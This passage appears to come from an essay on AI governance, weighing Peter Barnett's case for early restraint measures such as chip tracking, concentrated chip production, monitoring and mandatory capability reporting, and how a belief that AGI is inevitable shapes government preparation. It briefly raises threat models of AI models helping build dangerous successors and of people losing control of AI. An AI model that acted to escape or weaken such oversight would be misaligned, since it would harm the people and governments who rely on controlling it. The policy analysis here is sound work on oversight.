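One of the almost irreversible steps may also be near. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help build a directly harmful successor. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, summarizing METR's findings, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That suggests this step hasn't happened yet, though Barnett warns that people may not recognize such a threshold until they have passed it.

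He recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, improving the technology for monitoring them and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Uncertainty about how long the opportunity will last can't justify every precaution, so his case depends on these measures having fairly small drawbacks. The drawbacks of reporting rules are probably small. But chips that work only if they reveal their location would give governments considerable power over who can use computers, and restricting small buyers' purchases would strengthen the largest cloud companies.

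A belief in inevitability could stop governments from weighing the costs and benefits of early measures to restrain AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments will later want to restrain AI, and that early measures would raise their chance of succeeding from 10% to 50%. The measures then add 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points, to the chance that governments both want restraint and achieve it. An official who is sure that restraint can't work will put this benefit at zero and reject the measures. If enough officials do the same, chips will spread until restraint really can't work, even if nobody has decided to race.

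### Expecting AGI and preparing for it

Expecting AGI can also lead governments to do useful work. *The Stories We Govern By* describes Britain's AI Security Institute as accepting that AI models will inevitably become more powerful. The institute studies the risk of people losing control of AI alongside present problems such as bias and misuse. A government that thought powerful AI could easily be avoided might have put off this work.

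Preparation and prevention also need many of the same tools. To make companies use certain safety techniques, a state has to know who is training large models and where, and Peter Barnett argues that the infrastructure for this is largely the same as for a halt. An official who is convinced that AGI is coming therefore still has good reason to pay for chip monitoring and reporting rules, but much less reason to pay for diplomacy with China over a joint limit or for research into proving that a model has been deleted. A government that believes AGI is inevitable is probably most at risk of neglecting the last two.
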